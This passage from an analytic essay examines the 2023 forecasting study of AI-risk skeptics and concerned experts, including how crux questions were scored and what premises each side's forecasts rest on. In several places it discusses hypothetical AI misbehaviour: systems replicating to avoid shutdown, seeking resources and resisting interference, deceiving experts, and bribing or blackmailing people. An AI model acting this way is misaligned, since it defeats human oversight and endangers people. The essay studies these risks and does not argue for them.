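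The study had no comparison with a collaboration that didn't use AI, so it can't show that the language models helped. But it suggests that the participants in 2023 lacked a shared result to discuss. Researchers in the dispute about faces could all see the result they were arguing over, which came from a test that they had all helped to design. Most of the AI cruxes won't have a comparable result until 2030. Until then, a participant who doesn't change their view may be stubborn or may be waiting for the evidence that they named.

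### Could each side state the other's case?

Perhaps the groups disagreed because they had never understood each other. After the tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ended their study with a survey that asked everyone for each side's three best arguments. They grouped the answers by theme and compared each group's own arguments with the other group's version of them.

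The lists were similar. The skeptics reproduced five of the six themes in the concerned group's case, including the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and the concerned group reproduced about four of the skeptics' six. The skeptic Blake wrote in the concerned group's voice, complaining that skeptics had smugly dismissed instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down.

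A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version left out the concerned group's first theme, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The concerned group's version had no separate theme for two of the skeptics' reasons, that AI may not want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon, although some individual answers came close. Timing later turned out to be one of the largest differences between the groups.

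The skeptics' omission also helps explain why double cruxes were hard to find. Yael, a concerned participant, described extinction as "conjunctive" when summarizing the skeptics, meaning that many things would have to go wrong for it to happen. When giving the case for concern, Yael described non-extinction as conjunctive, meaning that many things would have to go right. Someone who holds either view can concede one of these things without changing their overall view. If both groups reason this way, both are in Ben's position, with several objections that are each sufficient, and neither has a single premise that would change its mind if it were given up.

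The survey is good evidence that both groups had heard each other's main arguments, but weaker evidence that they understood them. The lists pool the answers of 11 people, so a group could reproduce most of the other side's themes even if each member knew only two or three. The researchers also judged the similarity themselves, knowing who had written what. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a stricter exercise, the ideological Turing test, in which people write as if they held the opposing view and judges try to tell them from real believers. Blake might have passed, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not run such a test. They acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

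A person can also know an argument without knowing how much weight the other side puts on it. To test this, a skeptic could read what Vincent and Stella had written about AI and then predict how explosive economic growth would change each of their forecasts. A skeptic who expected both to rise would have misunderstood Stella, even if they could list every theme in the concerned group's case.

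## Which answers would bring two forecasters closer

Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer, but two people could both learn a lot and still disagree as much as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also scored each question by its value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. They call a question with a positive score a convergent crux and one with a negative score, where the answer is expected to widen the disagreement, a divergent crux.

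### Measuring a disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the gap in percentage points, but Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithmic scores, as they had for VOI. Take two people with forecasts p and q. If the second is right about the risk, the first could expect a better log score by switching to q, and if the first is right, the second would gain by switching to p. The disagreement D is the sum of these two gains. Each gain is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and together they simplify to

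D(p, q) = (p − q) × log[odds(p) / odds(q)]

where odds(p) is p / (1 − p). D is zero when the forecasts are equal. The same gap in points counts for more near zero: forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9% have a D of 0.493, while 40% and 62.7% have a D of 0.091.

VOD is the disagreement now, minus the disagreement expected after the answer to C:

VOD = D now − [P\*(C) × D if yes + (1 − P\*(C)) × D if no]

Dividing by D now gives the percent of maximum, because an answer can at most remove the whole disagreement.

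P\*(C) combines the two people's forecasts of C into a single probability. It is the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product), converted back into a probability. Forecasts of 1% and 99% combine to 50%, but 1% and 25% combine to 5.5%, well below their ordinary average of 13%. The method therefore gives a lot of weight to a person who is nearly certain.

In an extreme example from the study's appendix, one imaginary forecaster is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts AI doom at 60%, while another puts AGI and doom at 1% each. Both would put doom at 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and it would be zero if AGI arrived and 1.53 if it did not. Their combined probability of AGI is 50%, so they can expect a disagreement of about 0.77 once they learn whether it arrives. The VOD is therefore about 0.52, or 40% of the maximum.

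### Blake and Yael

The study's 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants form 121 pairs with one member from each group. On the one-hour version of the autonomous replication question, the pair with the median percent of maximum was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake put the probability of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%.

| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
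| Blake's P(U) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's P(U) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement D | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds on a yes are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which converts to a probability of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or 0.466. The VOD is 0.026, which matches the published figure of 5.35% of the original disagreement.

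In percentage points, Rosenberg and colleagues say this should shrink the gap from 22.7 to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. But the 5.35% is a share of D, which does not change in proportion to the gap. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The expected reduction is therefore about 1.0 point (4.6% of the gap), not 1.2 points (5.35%). The slip does not affect the scores or the ranking of the questions.

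A "yes" would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. All the expected convergence comes from a "no", which would reassure Yael. Even if Blake ignored the answer, learning it would still remove 5.0% of the disagreement.

### Why each person expects the other to move

The 5.35% is what an imaginary observer who combines both people's views of C would expect. Yael, who gives a yes a 31.5% chance, would expect a disagreement of 0.494, slightly more than today's. Blake, who gives it 15%, would expect 0.445, almost 10% below today's.

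By the law of total probability, Yael expects to stay at 22.9% on average after learning the answer. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, so Blake expects Yael to end up at about 21.1% on average.

If two people agree on the probability of C, neither can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement as D measures it. D is jointly convex, meaning that the D between two average forecasts is never larger than the average of the Ds. When both people give the possible answers the same weights, their average forecasts are the ones they hold today, so the D they expect after the answer is at least as large as today's. A convergent crux therefore requires the two people to disagree about how likely C is.

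The study's results fit this rule. The median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance of a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, and a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans in a Gallup poll would call AI the country's most important problem. The median scores on these questions were −1.95% and −1.47%. Both groups' median forecast that AI would become a partisan issue was 20%, and the score was zero.

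The rule also helps predict whether a question will bring the two forecasters closer or move them further apart. Skeptics' forecasts usually change little in absolute terms, so the score depends mostly on the concerned person. If that person thinks a bad sign is more likely than the skeptic does, the combined probability is lower than their own, and the observer expects them to be reassured. If they think a good sign is more likely than the skeptic does, the observer expects them to be disappointed and become more worried.

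### The autonomous-replication question

This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting 33 for which the one-hour version scored highest and 16 for which the ten-minute version did. The next best, on whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without permission, led for only seven pairs. The replication question had two chances to win, but each version on its own led for more pairs than any other question did. (The count leaves out explosive growth, which resolves in 2070.)

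The question did well because the groups disagreed about how likely a yes was and most people thought the question mattered. The concerned group's forecasts for a yes ranged from 3% to 60%, with a median of 25%, while eight of the 11 skeptics said 4% or less. Some people in the concerned group gave low forecasts because they doubted that the AI would evade deactivation, which a yes required. Zoe pointed out that copies running on cloud hardware leave logs people could use to trace them.

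Rosenberg and colleagues overstate the agreement when they say that nearly all the participants would update in the same direction. After a yes, two concerned participants would lower their forecasts a lot, and Zoe would be a bit less worried because the evaluations had worked. James, a skeptic, thought a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

VOD depends heavily on which two forecasters are compared. Kim, the skeptic whose forecast would rise from 0.02% to 5% after a yes, gave a yes a 0.1% chance. The same calculation for Kim and Yael gives a VOD of about 15% of the maximum. A yes would cut their disagreement by two-thirds, but about nine-tenths of the expected convergence comes from a no, because the combined probability of a yes is only 2%.

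Kim can also be paired with Ume, whose forecast would fall from 60% to 3% after a yes. That would bring them almost together, with Kim slightly more worried. But Ume gave a yes only a 6% chance, and a no would raise Ume's forecast to about 64%. The combined probability of a yes is 0.8%, so the question scores about −10%. Each participant belongs to 11 pairs, so one unusual set of answers like Ume's can affect many scores at once.

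A no answer to a crux would bring a skeptic and a worried person closer by making both less worried, the worried person by more, not by leading them to a compromise between their forecasts. The concerned group's median forecast after a no was 22.8%, down from 25%, while the skeptics' stayed at 0.1%. If the replication question resolves no at the end of 2030, the groups will still disagree by a factor of more than 200.

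### Questions that push people apart

The question with the most negative median score, at −10.33%, was whether three of the five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median pair was Riley, from the concerned group, and Claire, a skeptic. Riley's forecast of 30% would fall to 15% if the answer were yes and rise to 33.8% if it were no. Claire's forecast of 0.0000001% would not change in either case.

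A yes would halve the gap between Riley and Claire. But Riley gave it a 20% chance and Claire 1%, which combine to 4.8%, so the observer expects a no. That would make Riley more worried and leave Claire's forecast unchanged. The published conversion to percentage points repeats the earlier slip, giving an expected gap of 33.1 points, while weighting the gaps directly gives about 32.9.

Claire's forecast looks too extreme to support a result, and an appendix records that an initial forecast of exactly that size was a typo for 0.0001%. With the corrected figure the score is −10.8%, so the error hardly matters here.

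Riley and Claire disagree about whose judgment counts as evidence. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts if the researchers changed their minds, and the other two would worry less. Gus reasoned that the researchers had not convinced him so far, so his response would depend on why they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a question makes a poor crux if its answer depends on people who clearly belong to one side.

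Policy questions diverged for a different reason. Everyone in the concerned group who answered would be less worried if the US adopted at least four of Muehlhauser's policies, and the group thought this much more likely than the skeptics did, so the score was −7.10%. In the one-hour version, the concerned group still found the policies reassuring, but its median probability that they would be adopted was lower than the skeptics', and the score was +0.05%.

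### Closing a gap and finding a premise

Disagreement scores and VOI often pick out different questions. The figures below are medians, and those in a row may come from different people.

| Question, in brief | P(C): concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's P(U): yes / no | VOI, % of maximum: concerned / skeptics | VOD, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown (one-hour version) | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% / 0.90% | +5.35% |
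| Computing needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.06% / 0.00% | +1.43% |
| Superforecasters put AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% / 1.15% | +0.57% |
| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.00% / 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Explosive economic growth by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 8.93% / 0.02% | −5.34% |
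| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% / 0.00% | −10.33% |

The concerned group's two most informative questions, on growth and on the researchers, were among the worst at bringing pairs of forecasters closer together. The question about a sudden fall in computing needs was almost uninformative for most people in both groups, yet it had the second-highest VOD before division by the maximum.

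This happens partly because the VOI of a small update is roughly proportional to its square, while the effect on D is roughly proportional to the update itself. A concerned person who moves from 25% to 23.1% after a "no" answer has learned very little, since the divergence is only 0.0004. But the same move reduces their disagreement with someone at 0.1% by nearly a tenth, from 0.628 to 0.569. Many small reassurances can therefore score well on VOD without addressing the premise that either forecast depends on.

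The replication question was the best in the study for closing gaps between forecasters, but it removes only about 0.01% of Blake's uncertainty about U, and a yes would multiply Blake's forecast by only 1.1. It shows almost nothing about why Blake is at 0.2%, except that this capability is not the reason. Even for Yael, it removes only 1.35% of the uncertainty.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried person at 25% both give C a 10% chance. The skeptic would go to 0.9% after a yes and 0.011% after a no, while the worried person would not react to either. C carries most of the skeptic's forecast, and its VOI is 22% of the maximum, far above the typical scores in the study. Its VOD is about −30%, because the likely answer would make the skeptic even more confident. (In percentage points the expected gap would not change at all. The logarithm turns a fall from 0.1%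 to 0.011% into a much larger disagreement.)

The two scores coincide when one person's forecast depends on a premise that the other disputes. Forecaster A and the worried person from the double-crux example disagree about whether anyone will build a dangerously powerful AI before 2100, and learning the answer would remove more than 99% of their disagreement about U in expectation. In the 2023 study, no question resolving by 2030 came close to that for the median pair. The AI question could resolve yes at any time before 2100, but it can't resolve no until then.

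## What the skeptics' low AI forecasts rested on

The 11 skeptics in the 2023 study gave several reasons for their low forecasts, and their answers to other questions let us check how much each reason can explain. They did not all need the same explanation, because their starting forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. The lowest was probably a typing error for 0.0001%, but even then the highest forecast was 30,000 times the lowest, while the medians of the two groups differed by a factor of 250. The skeptic at 3% was Eve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code. Eve's forecast was closer to that of the least worried member of the concerned group, at 4%, than to any other skeptic's.

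Suppose a skeptic who gave up one premise would raise their forecast to 25%, the concerned group's median. A skeptic forecasting 3% would need to be at least 88% sure of that premise beforehand. The median skeptic, at 0.1%, would need to be at least 99.6% sure, and someone at 0.0001% would need to be at least 99.9996% sure. A firm opinion could explain Eve's forecast, but the lowest forecasts would require either near-certainty or a combination of several premises.

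### "Powerful AI will not arrive"

The skeptics mostly expected powerful AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median skeptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

Given a 10% chance of no powerful AI, the ceiling on the removal ratio means that certainty that it would arrive could multiply a forecast by at most 1/0.9, which would raise the median skeptic's from 0.1% to 0.11%. The skeptics gave more weight than the concerned group to a future in which people develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely (a median of 20.4%, against 4%). When both possibilities are counted, certainty about development and deployment could raise the forecast by a factor of about 1.4. The typical skeptic therefore does not resemble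 Forecaster A, although an individual skeptic still might, since these are group medians.

The results for the questions about AI abilities support the same conclusion. Learning whether AI could do a set of coding tasks, solve new mathematical problems or forecast well by 2030 would not change the median skeptic's forecast at all. The median skeptic's value of information was effectively zero on 18 of the 37 questions.

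The skeptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. The researchers asked in what year, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

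In their written answers and three follow-up calls, the skeptics gave several reasons for the delay they expected. Some expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Some cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find physical skills harder than abstract reasoning, and thought AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Others thought useful training data might run out or AI might cost too much to deploy. Two said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

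Quentin, a concerned participant, replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people or act through computer systems. Another question in the study was whether, by 2030, an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.20% if it could and 0.12% if it could not. Flint, a skeptic, had argued that extinction would first require AI with a major physical presence in our lives, but gave the robot a 75% chance and stayed at 1.1% either way. Flint's low forecast therefore did not depend on robots lacking this particular skill, perhaps because building a model car is too small a step towards the physical presence Flint had in mind.

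The 2450 date is hard to interpret because a median date shows only that the person gives less than a 50% chance to anything earlier. A skeptic who gives displacement by 2100 a 10% chance and one who gives it 0.1% could both answer 2450. If catastrophe requires displacement, this premise could lower the forecast by a factor of up to 10 for the first skeptic and up to 1,000 for the second. An interviewer would have to ask for the chance of displacement by 2100 to tell them apart. The question also covers some benign futures, such as one in which people willingly defer to AI advisers who serve them well, and some participants said they would not necessarily see displacement as bad.

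### Changing the outcome instead of the condition

The skeptics also argued that it is hard to kill everyone and that 2100 is too soon. Neither reason makes a good conditional question, since nothing that happens by 2030 will show whether a few people could survive an AI catastrophe. Researchers can instead vary U by asking for a forecast of a similar outcome that does not depend on the premise. If a skeptic thinks extinction is unlikely only because some people would survive, they should think a disaster with survivors is much more likely.

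Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several such outcomes, partly in a survey that a participant suggested. The "bad outcomes" in the table are three kinds of AI-caused extinction (through human misuse, intentionally by AI, or unintentionally by AI), a halving of the population, and two kinds of collapse in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The figures are group medians.

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned group |
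|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.1% | 25% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Comparing the top two rows comes close to a real removal test. Almost any existential catastrophe would also kill more than 60% of humanity, so dividing the forecast for existential catastrophe by the forecast for deaths on that scale gives the chance that such a disaster becomes existential. That chance is about 10% for the skeptics and 78% for the concerned group. If the skeptics stopped assuming that humanity would probably recover, their existential forecast would rise about tenfold, to 1%, a much larger change than if they gave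 up their doubts about powerful AI. But the concerned group's forecast would be 32% on the same basis, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement goes beyond whether a small number of people would survive.

The rise from 1% to 7.6% is less informative, because the wider set includes outcomes that have little to do with extinction. The skeptics' median forecast for a large drop in well-being by 2100 from people misusing AI was 4%, twice the concerned group's. That outcome alone could account for more than half of the 7.6%. Someone can believe that governments will use AI to make many people miserable without thinking an AI system is any more likely to kill everyone.

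Rosenberg and colleagues take the similar totals over a thousand years, 30% and 40%, as evidence that the groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will. The skeptics' figures for the three periods fit a simple story about timing less well. Their 7.6% covers the 77 years from the survey to 2100, a rate of about 10% per century. The rate for the next century is 12%, and after 2200 it falls to about 2.4% per century. If 2100 were simply too soon, the rate should have jumped after that date. (The three medians also add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because they come from different people.)

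The skeptics' low forecasts for extinction in particular may still depend on the date. James, a skeptic, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to develop the AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and still more for it to kill everyone. The combined figures for extinction and misery can't test this, since a falling risk of misery could hide a rising risk of extinction. A better test would keep the definition of existential catastrophe and change only the date, to 2200.

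Changing the outcome U identifies the premise a forecast depends on only if the two outcomes differ in just one respect. The thousand-year question changes both the deadline and the kind of harm, and it also allows time for almost every other premise to fail. The skeptics' 30% forecast on that question therefore shows that they did not think AI was harmless, but not which premise kept their forecast for 2100 at 0.1%.

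### Would AI want to, and would anyone stop it?

The same survey divided extinction by 2100 into three routes, and the groups disagreed most about the routes that do not involve human misuse.

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

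If the difference over whether humanity would recover (10% against 78%) applies equally to all three routes, it accounts for a factor of about 8 in each ratio. The groups would then remain only about twofold apart on misuse but more than 70-fold apart on AI that kills people intentionally. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that beliefs about what goals AI would have explain much of the remaining gap.

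The skeptics gave several reasons for their low forecasts. Gus said that an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics as deciding to kill humans. Blake said that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Ash argued that violence is risky and uses up resources, which is why predators choose carefully when to attack. Dean made a similar point about deception, and he also expected developers to detect deceptive systems before they became very capable.

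The concerned participants replied that an AI would not need to hate people. Stella argued that an AI with a limited goal could still have reasons to gather resources and avoid interference, and that someone would eventually build one with an unlimited goal. Xander thought that an AI expanding beyond Earth would have little reason to leave the planet's resources to humans. Teshi thought that a much more capable AI's aims would shape the planet, much as human aims now shape it more than other mammals' aims do.

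The skeptics doubted that AI would be hostile, but not all of them were nearly certain it wouldn't be. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few other skeptics would find that high. If Gus became certain that it would, Gus's forecast could rise by a factor of at most 6.7. For someone who put the chance at 1%, the forecast could rise by a factor of up to 100. The same argument could therefore be a minor doubt for one skeptic and a premise that another's forecast depends on.

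The questions each group found most informative also help identify these premises. The table lists the top five questions resolving by 2030, in order of median VOI. The percentages are also medians, but the median percentage and the median VOI often come from different people, so the percentages do not always follow the same order.

| Rank | Skeptics | % of maximum | Concerned group | % of maximum |
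|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superforecasters put AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.15% | Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% |
| 2 | Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% |
| 3 | AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own | 0.03% | AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown (one-hour version) | 1.35% |
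| 4 | Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.04% | The same question (ten-minute version) | 1.74% |
| 5 | An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 0.03% | There is a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% |

The two lists overlap only in the questions about people changing their minds. (By percent of maximum, the replication question would come second for the skeptics, at 0.90%.) The concerned group's second question is about a war between major powers, not AI. Such a war would raise that group's median forecast to 40%, but the skeptics' only to 0.2%.

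The skeptics' second question fits their argument that it is hard to kill everyone. Their median forecast would be 0.75% if superforecasters became confident that technology capable of causing extinction would exist by 2100, and 0.19% if they did not. Both figures exceed the group's overall median of 0.1% because the medians come from different people. The gap between the two conditional forecasts still suggests that the lack of a suitable weapon matters to some skeptics.

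The questions about power-seeking had surprisingly little effect on the skeptics' forecasts. If developers tried to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it did something like taking over a bank account or hacking a weapons system, the median skeptic's forecast would be 0.20%. If a leading model showed that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period, the forecast would be 0.22%. An AI that influenced an election without human direction would have a bigger effect, raising the forecast to 1% according to the study's tables (1.5% according to its discussion), but the skeptics put the chance of this below 0.5%.

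The effects may have been weak partly because the shutdown question tests two premises together. A yes means that an AI sought power, which is evidence against the premise that it wouldn't. It also means that developers noticed and tried to stop it, which supports the premise that society will respond. A skeptic who relied on both premises could therefore barely change their forecast. Separate questions about whether the AI sought power and whether the attempt to stop it worked would have shown which premise mattered.

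The policy questions don't test trust in society's response very well either. The skeptics' median forecast would be 0.14% if the US did not adopt the proposed AI policies by 2030, barely above the 0.10% if it did. But several skeptics expected people to act once AI became visibly dangerous. Hank, for example, thought people would shut the systems down as their behaviour became more harmful. A failure to pass laws before that point would not contradict this view. To test it, the study would have needed a question about a failed response to an actual accident.

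A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would leave the skeptics' median forecast at 0.10%. This looks odd, because their case partly depends on humans being able to control AI. They might expect developers to keep AI safe by testing and correcting it, without any general theory. They might also distrust the judges, because the question let experts chosen by the concerned group decide whether the problem had been solved. The unchanged median is consistent with either explanation.

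### When the crux is other people

Each group's top question was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics' median forecast would be 1% if the median superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030, and 0.02% if not. The views of the five named alignment researchers would change the concerned group's forecasts most, but would not affect the median skeptic's.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants were treating their peers' opinions as evidence. If careful people whose reasoning they trusted became worried, something must have happened to worry them. But the question leaves the cause open. It could be a disaster, a new weapon, a better argument or a discovery about how AI systems form goals, and each would undermine a different premise. An interviewer therefore learns whom the skeptic trusts, but not which premise the forecast depends on.

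Questions about whether superforecasters will change their minds have a built-in advantage in the rankings because they can combine several weak cruxes. Imagine a skeptic at 0.1% who can think of five unrelated discoveries, each with a 1% chance of happening by 2030 and each enough to raise the forecast to 1%. A question about any one of them would score about 2% of the maximum. If superforecasters would change their minds whenever at least one of the discoveries was made, a question about whether they had done so would score about 10%, even though it names none of the discoveries. An interviewer who gets such an answer should ask what the person imagines their peers had learned, and then write questions about that.

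The skeptics also trusted their peers only partly. They gave a 5% chance that superforecasters would reach 5% or more, but in that case they would raise their own forecast only to 1%. They could not coherently have planned to adopt the full 5%, because a forecaster at 0.1% can give at most a 2% chance to later reaching 5%.

### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups' views on AI followed partly from their different worldviews. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They thought new technologies usually take longer to spread than people predict, and that old ones persist. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while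 the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a solid basis in something like mathematics. Three skeptics named the long chain of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Teshi, in the concerned group, described the skeptics' approach as "default-success" and her own group's as "default-failure". The choice of default can change a forecast greatly. Forecaster B's five steps, at 25% each, give a probability of 0.1%. If safety instead needs five independent safeguards to hold, each 95% reliable, the probability that at least one fails is 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, though neither set of inputs looks extreme.

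The worldview explanation fits the pattern of the skeptics' answers. A theoretical solution to alignment would not change their forecasts, and four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI systems pursuing convergent instrumental goals would raise the median only to 0.15%. Real interference in an election would raise it to 1%. But the explanation is hard to test, because a general distrust of theory could explain almost any of the reasons they gave, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure that distrust.

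Distrust of the concerned group's argument also cannot justify a very low forecast by itself. Suppose a skeptic would forecast 25% if convinced that the argument was sound. A forecast of 0.1% then implies at most a 0.4% chance that it is. Many people think long arguments about the future usually fail, but few would say they fail at least 99.6% of the time. A skeptic could answer that even a sound version of the argument would justify much less than 25%, perhaps because killing everyone is difficult. The forecast would then depend on that second premise as well as on distrust.

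### What public arguments add

Language models can also look for premises in what people have already said. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) applied this method to the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, and a revised version covers episodes up to March 2026. Two models separately split each guest's views on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared the two breakdowns and produced a final one. The models classified each premise as a definition, a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment. For 76% of the conclusions, they also had to add premises that the speaker seemed to take for granted.

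On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments and judged the conclusions incompatible in 7,526 of them. They then looked for the "root" of each disagreement, a clash between premises that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots but only 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but only 10.7% of the premises. Facts were the most common kind of premise but only 19% of the roots. Value judgments made up 11% of the roots.

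In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven points of conflict, four of which would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. This resembles the removal test, but it removes a disagreement between two people instead of a premise from one person's forecast.

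Koçak and colleagues summarize the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, without the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures people cannot foresee. The researchers matched the two sides' arguments by hand, so the summary partly reflects their own reading. It fits the 2023 survey, where the gap was widest for extinction caused by AI itself.

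The podcast analysis also cites the 2023 study as independent support for its finding that disagreement about existential risk is mostly not about values, but it has no separate category for beliefs about what counts as good evidence. A guest who distrusts every argument with many steps would probably be recorded as disagreeing about several causal claims, and the models would not show what those disagreements had in common.

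Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, good evidence that the models can report what people said. But guests may not mention the premise that matters most to them, and the method assigns no probabilities to the premises they do mention. A common optimistic argument on the podcast was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but in the 2023 data, doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100 could explain only about a tenth of a doubling in the median skeptic's forecast. To find out whether LeCun's forecast depends on progress being gradual, an interviewer would still have to ask him how likely a catastrophe would be if progress were sudden.

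## Premises that these methods miss

Neither of the Forecasting Research Institute's two AI studies found a skeptic like Forecaster A, whose 0.1% forecast depends on one near-certain premise. Perhaps none of the skeptics had such a premise, or the methods may have missed one. An interviewer can test for most of the ways the methods could miss such a premise.

### Questions that resolve too early

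The 2023 study looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, while U covers the period to 2100. For the median pair of forecasters, the best crux would remove about 5% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the period to 2030 may be too short to settle much about the rest of the century, and that better questions may exist.

An early deadline can greatly lower a question's score, as forecaster A's numbers show. A gives a 0.5% chance that premise D will fail by 2100, and learning whether it does would remove 68% of A's uncertainty about U. Suppose a tenth of that chance falls before the end of 2030, so that the question "Will D fail by 2030?" has a 0.05% chance of a yes. That answer would still raise A's forecast to 20%, but the question scores only 5.6% of the maximum. The median skeptic's best question in 2023 scored 9.5%, so a score of that size doesn't rule out a premise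 like D.

The deadline has an even larger effect on the disagreement score. A and the worried person from the double-crux example disagree about whether anyone will build a dangerously powerful AI before 2100, and learning the answer would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. If each of them places a tenth of their probability before 2030, learning the answer to the same question with a 2030 deadline would remove only about 0.2%.

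Two people can disagree a lot because they disagree about one premise. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues' report, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but they put the chance of that growth at 1% and 44%. Learning whether the growth happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. Despite this example, Rosenberg and colleagues reason that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to help much, because otherwise they would already disagree less.

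To test for this problem, an interviewer can ask about the same event with several deadlines and see whether the score rises as the deadline gets later. The 2023 study included two questions about growth that allow a rough comparison. The first, whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, scored zero for the median participant in both groups. The second, whether the world would see a year of explosive growth by 2070, was the concerned group's most informative question, at 8.9% of the maximum. However, the threshold changed along with the deadline, and some participants had dismissed the 4% question because the US grew that fast in the late 1990s. The 2070 question scored only 0.02% for the skeptics, so the later deadline barely raised their score on this subject.

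The remedy is to drop the requirement that a question resolve. An interviewer can ask A, "Suppose you learned that D is false. What would you forecast?" A can answer 20% today. However, nobody will score the answer, and an undated hypothetical can't serve as a warning. An interviewer could therefore use hypotheticals to find the premise and write dated questions only about that premise.

### One premise behind five reasons

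A forecaster can also give several reasons that all depend on a single belief they never mention. Suppose Nora is 99.7% sure that the world changes slowly. She thinks catastrophe would take five steps. If she is right about slow change, each step is 10% likely, and if she is wrong, each is 80% likely. Her forecast is

P(U) = 0.997 × 0.1⁵ + 0.003 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.00099, or about 0.1%.

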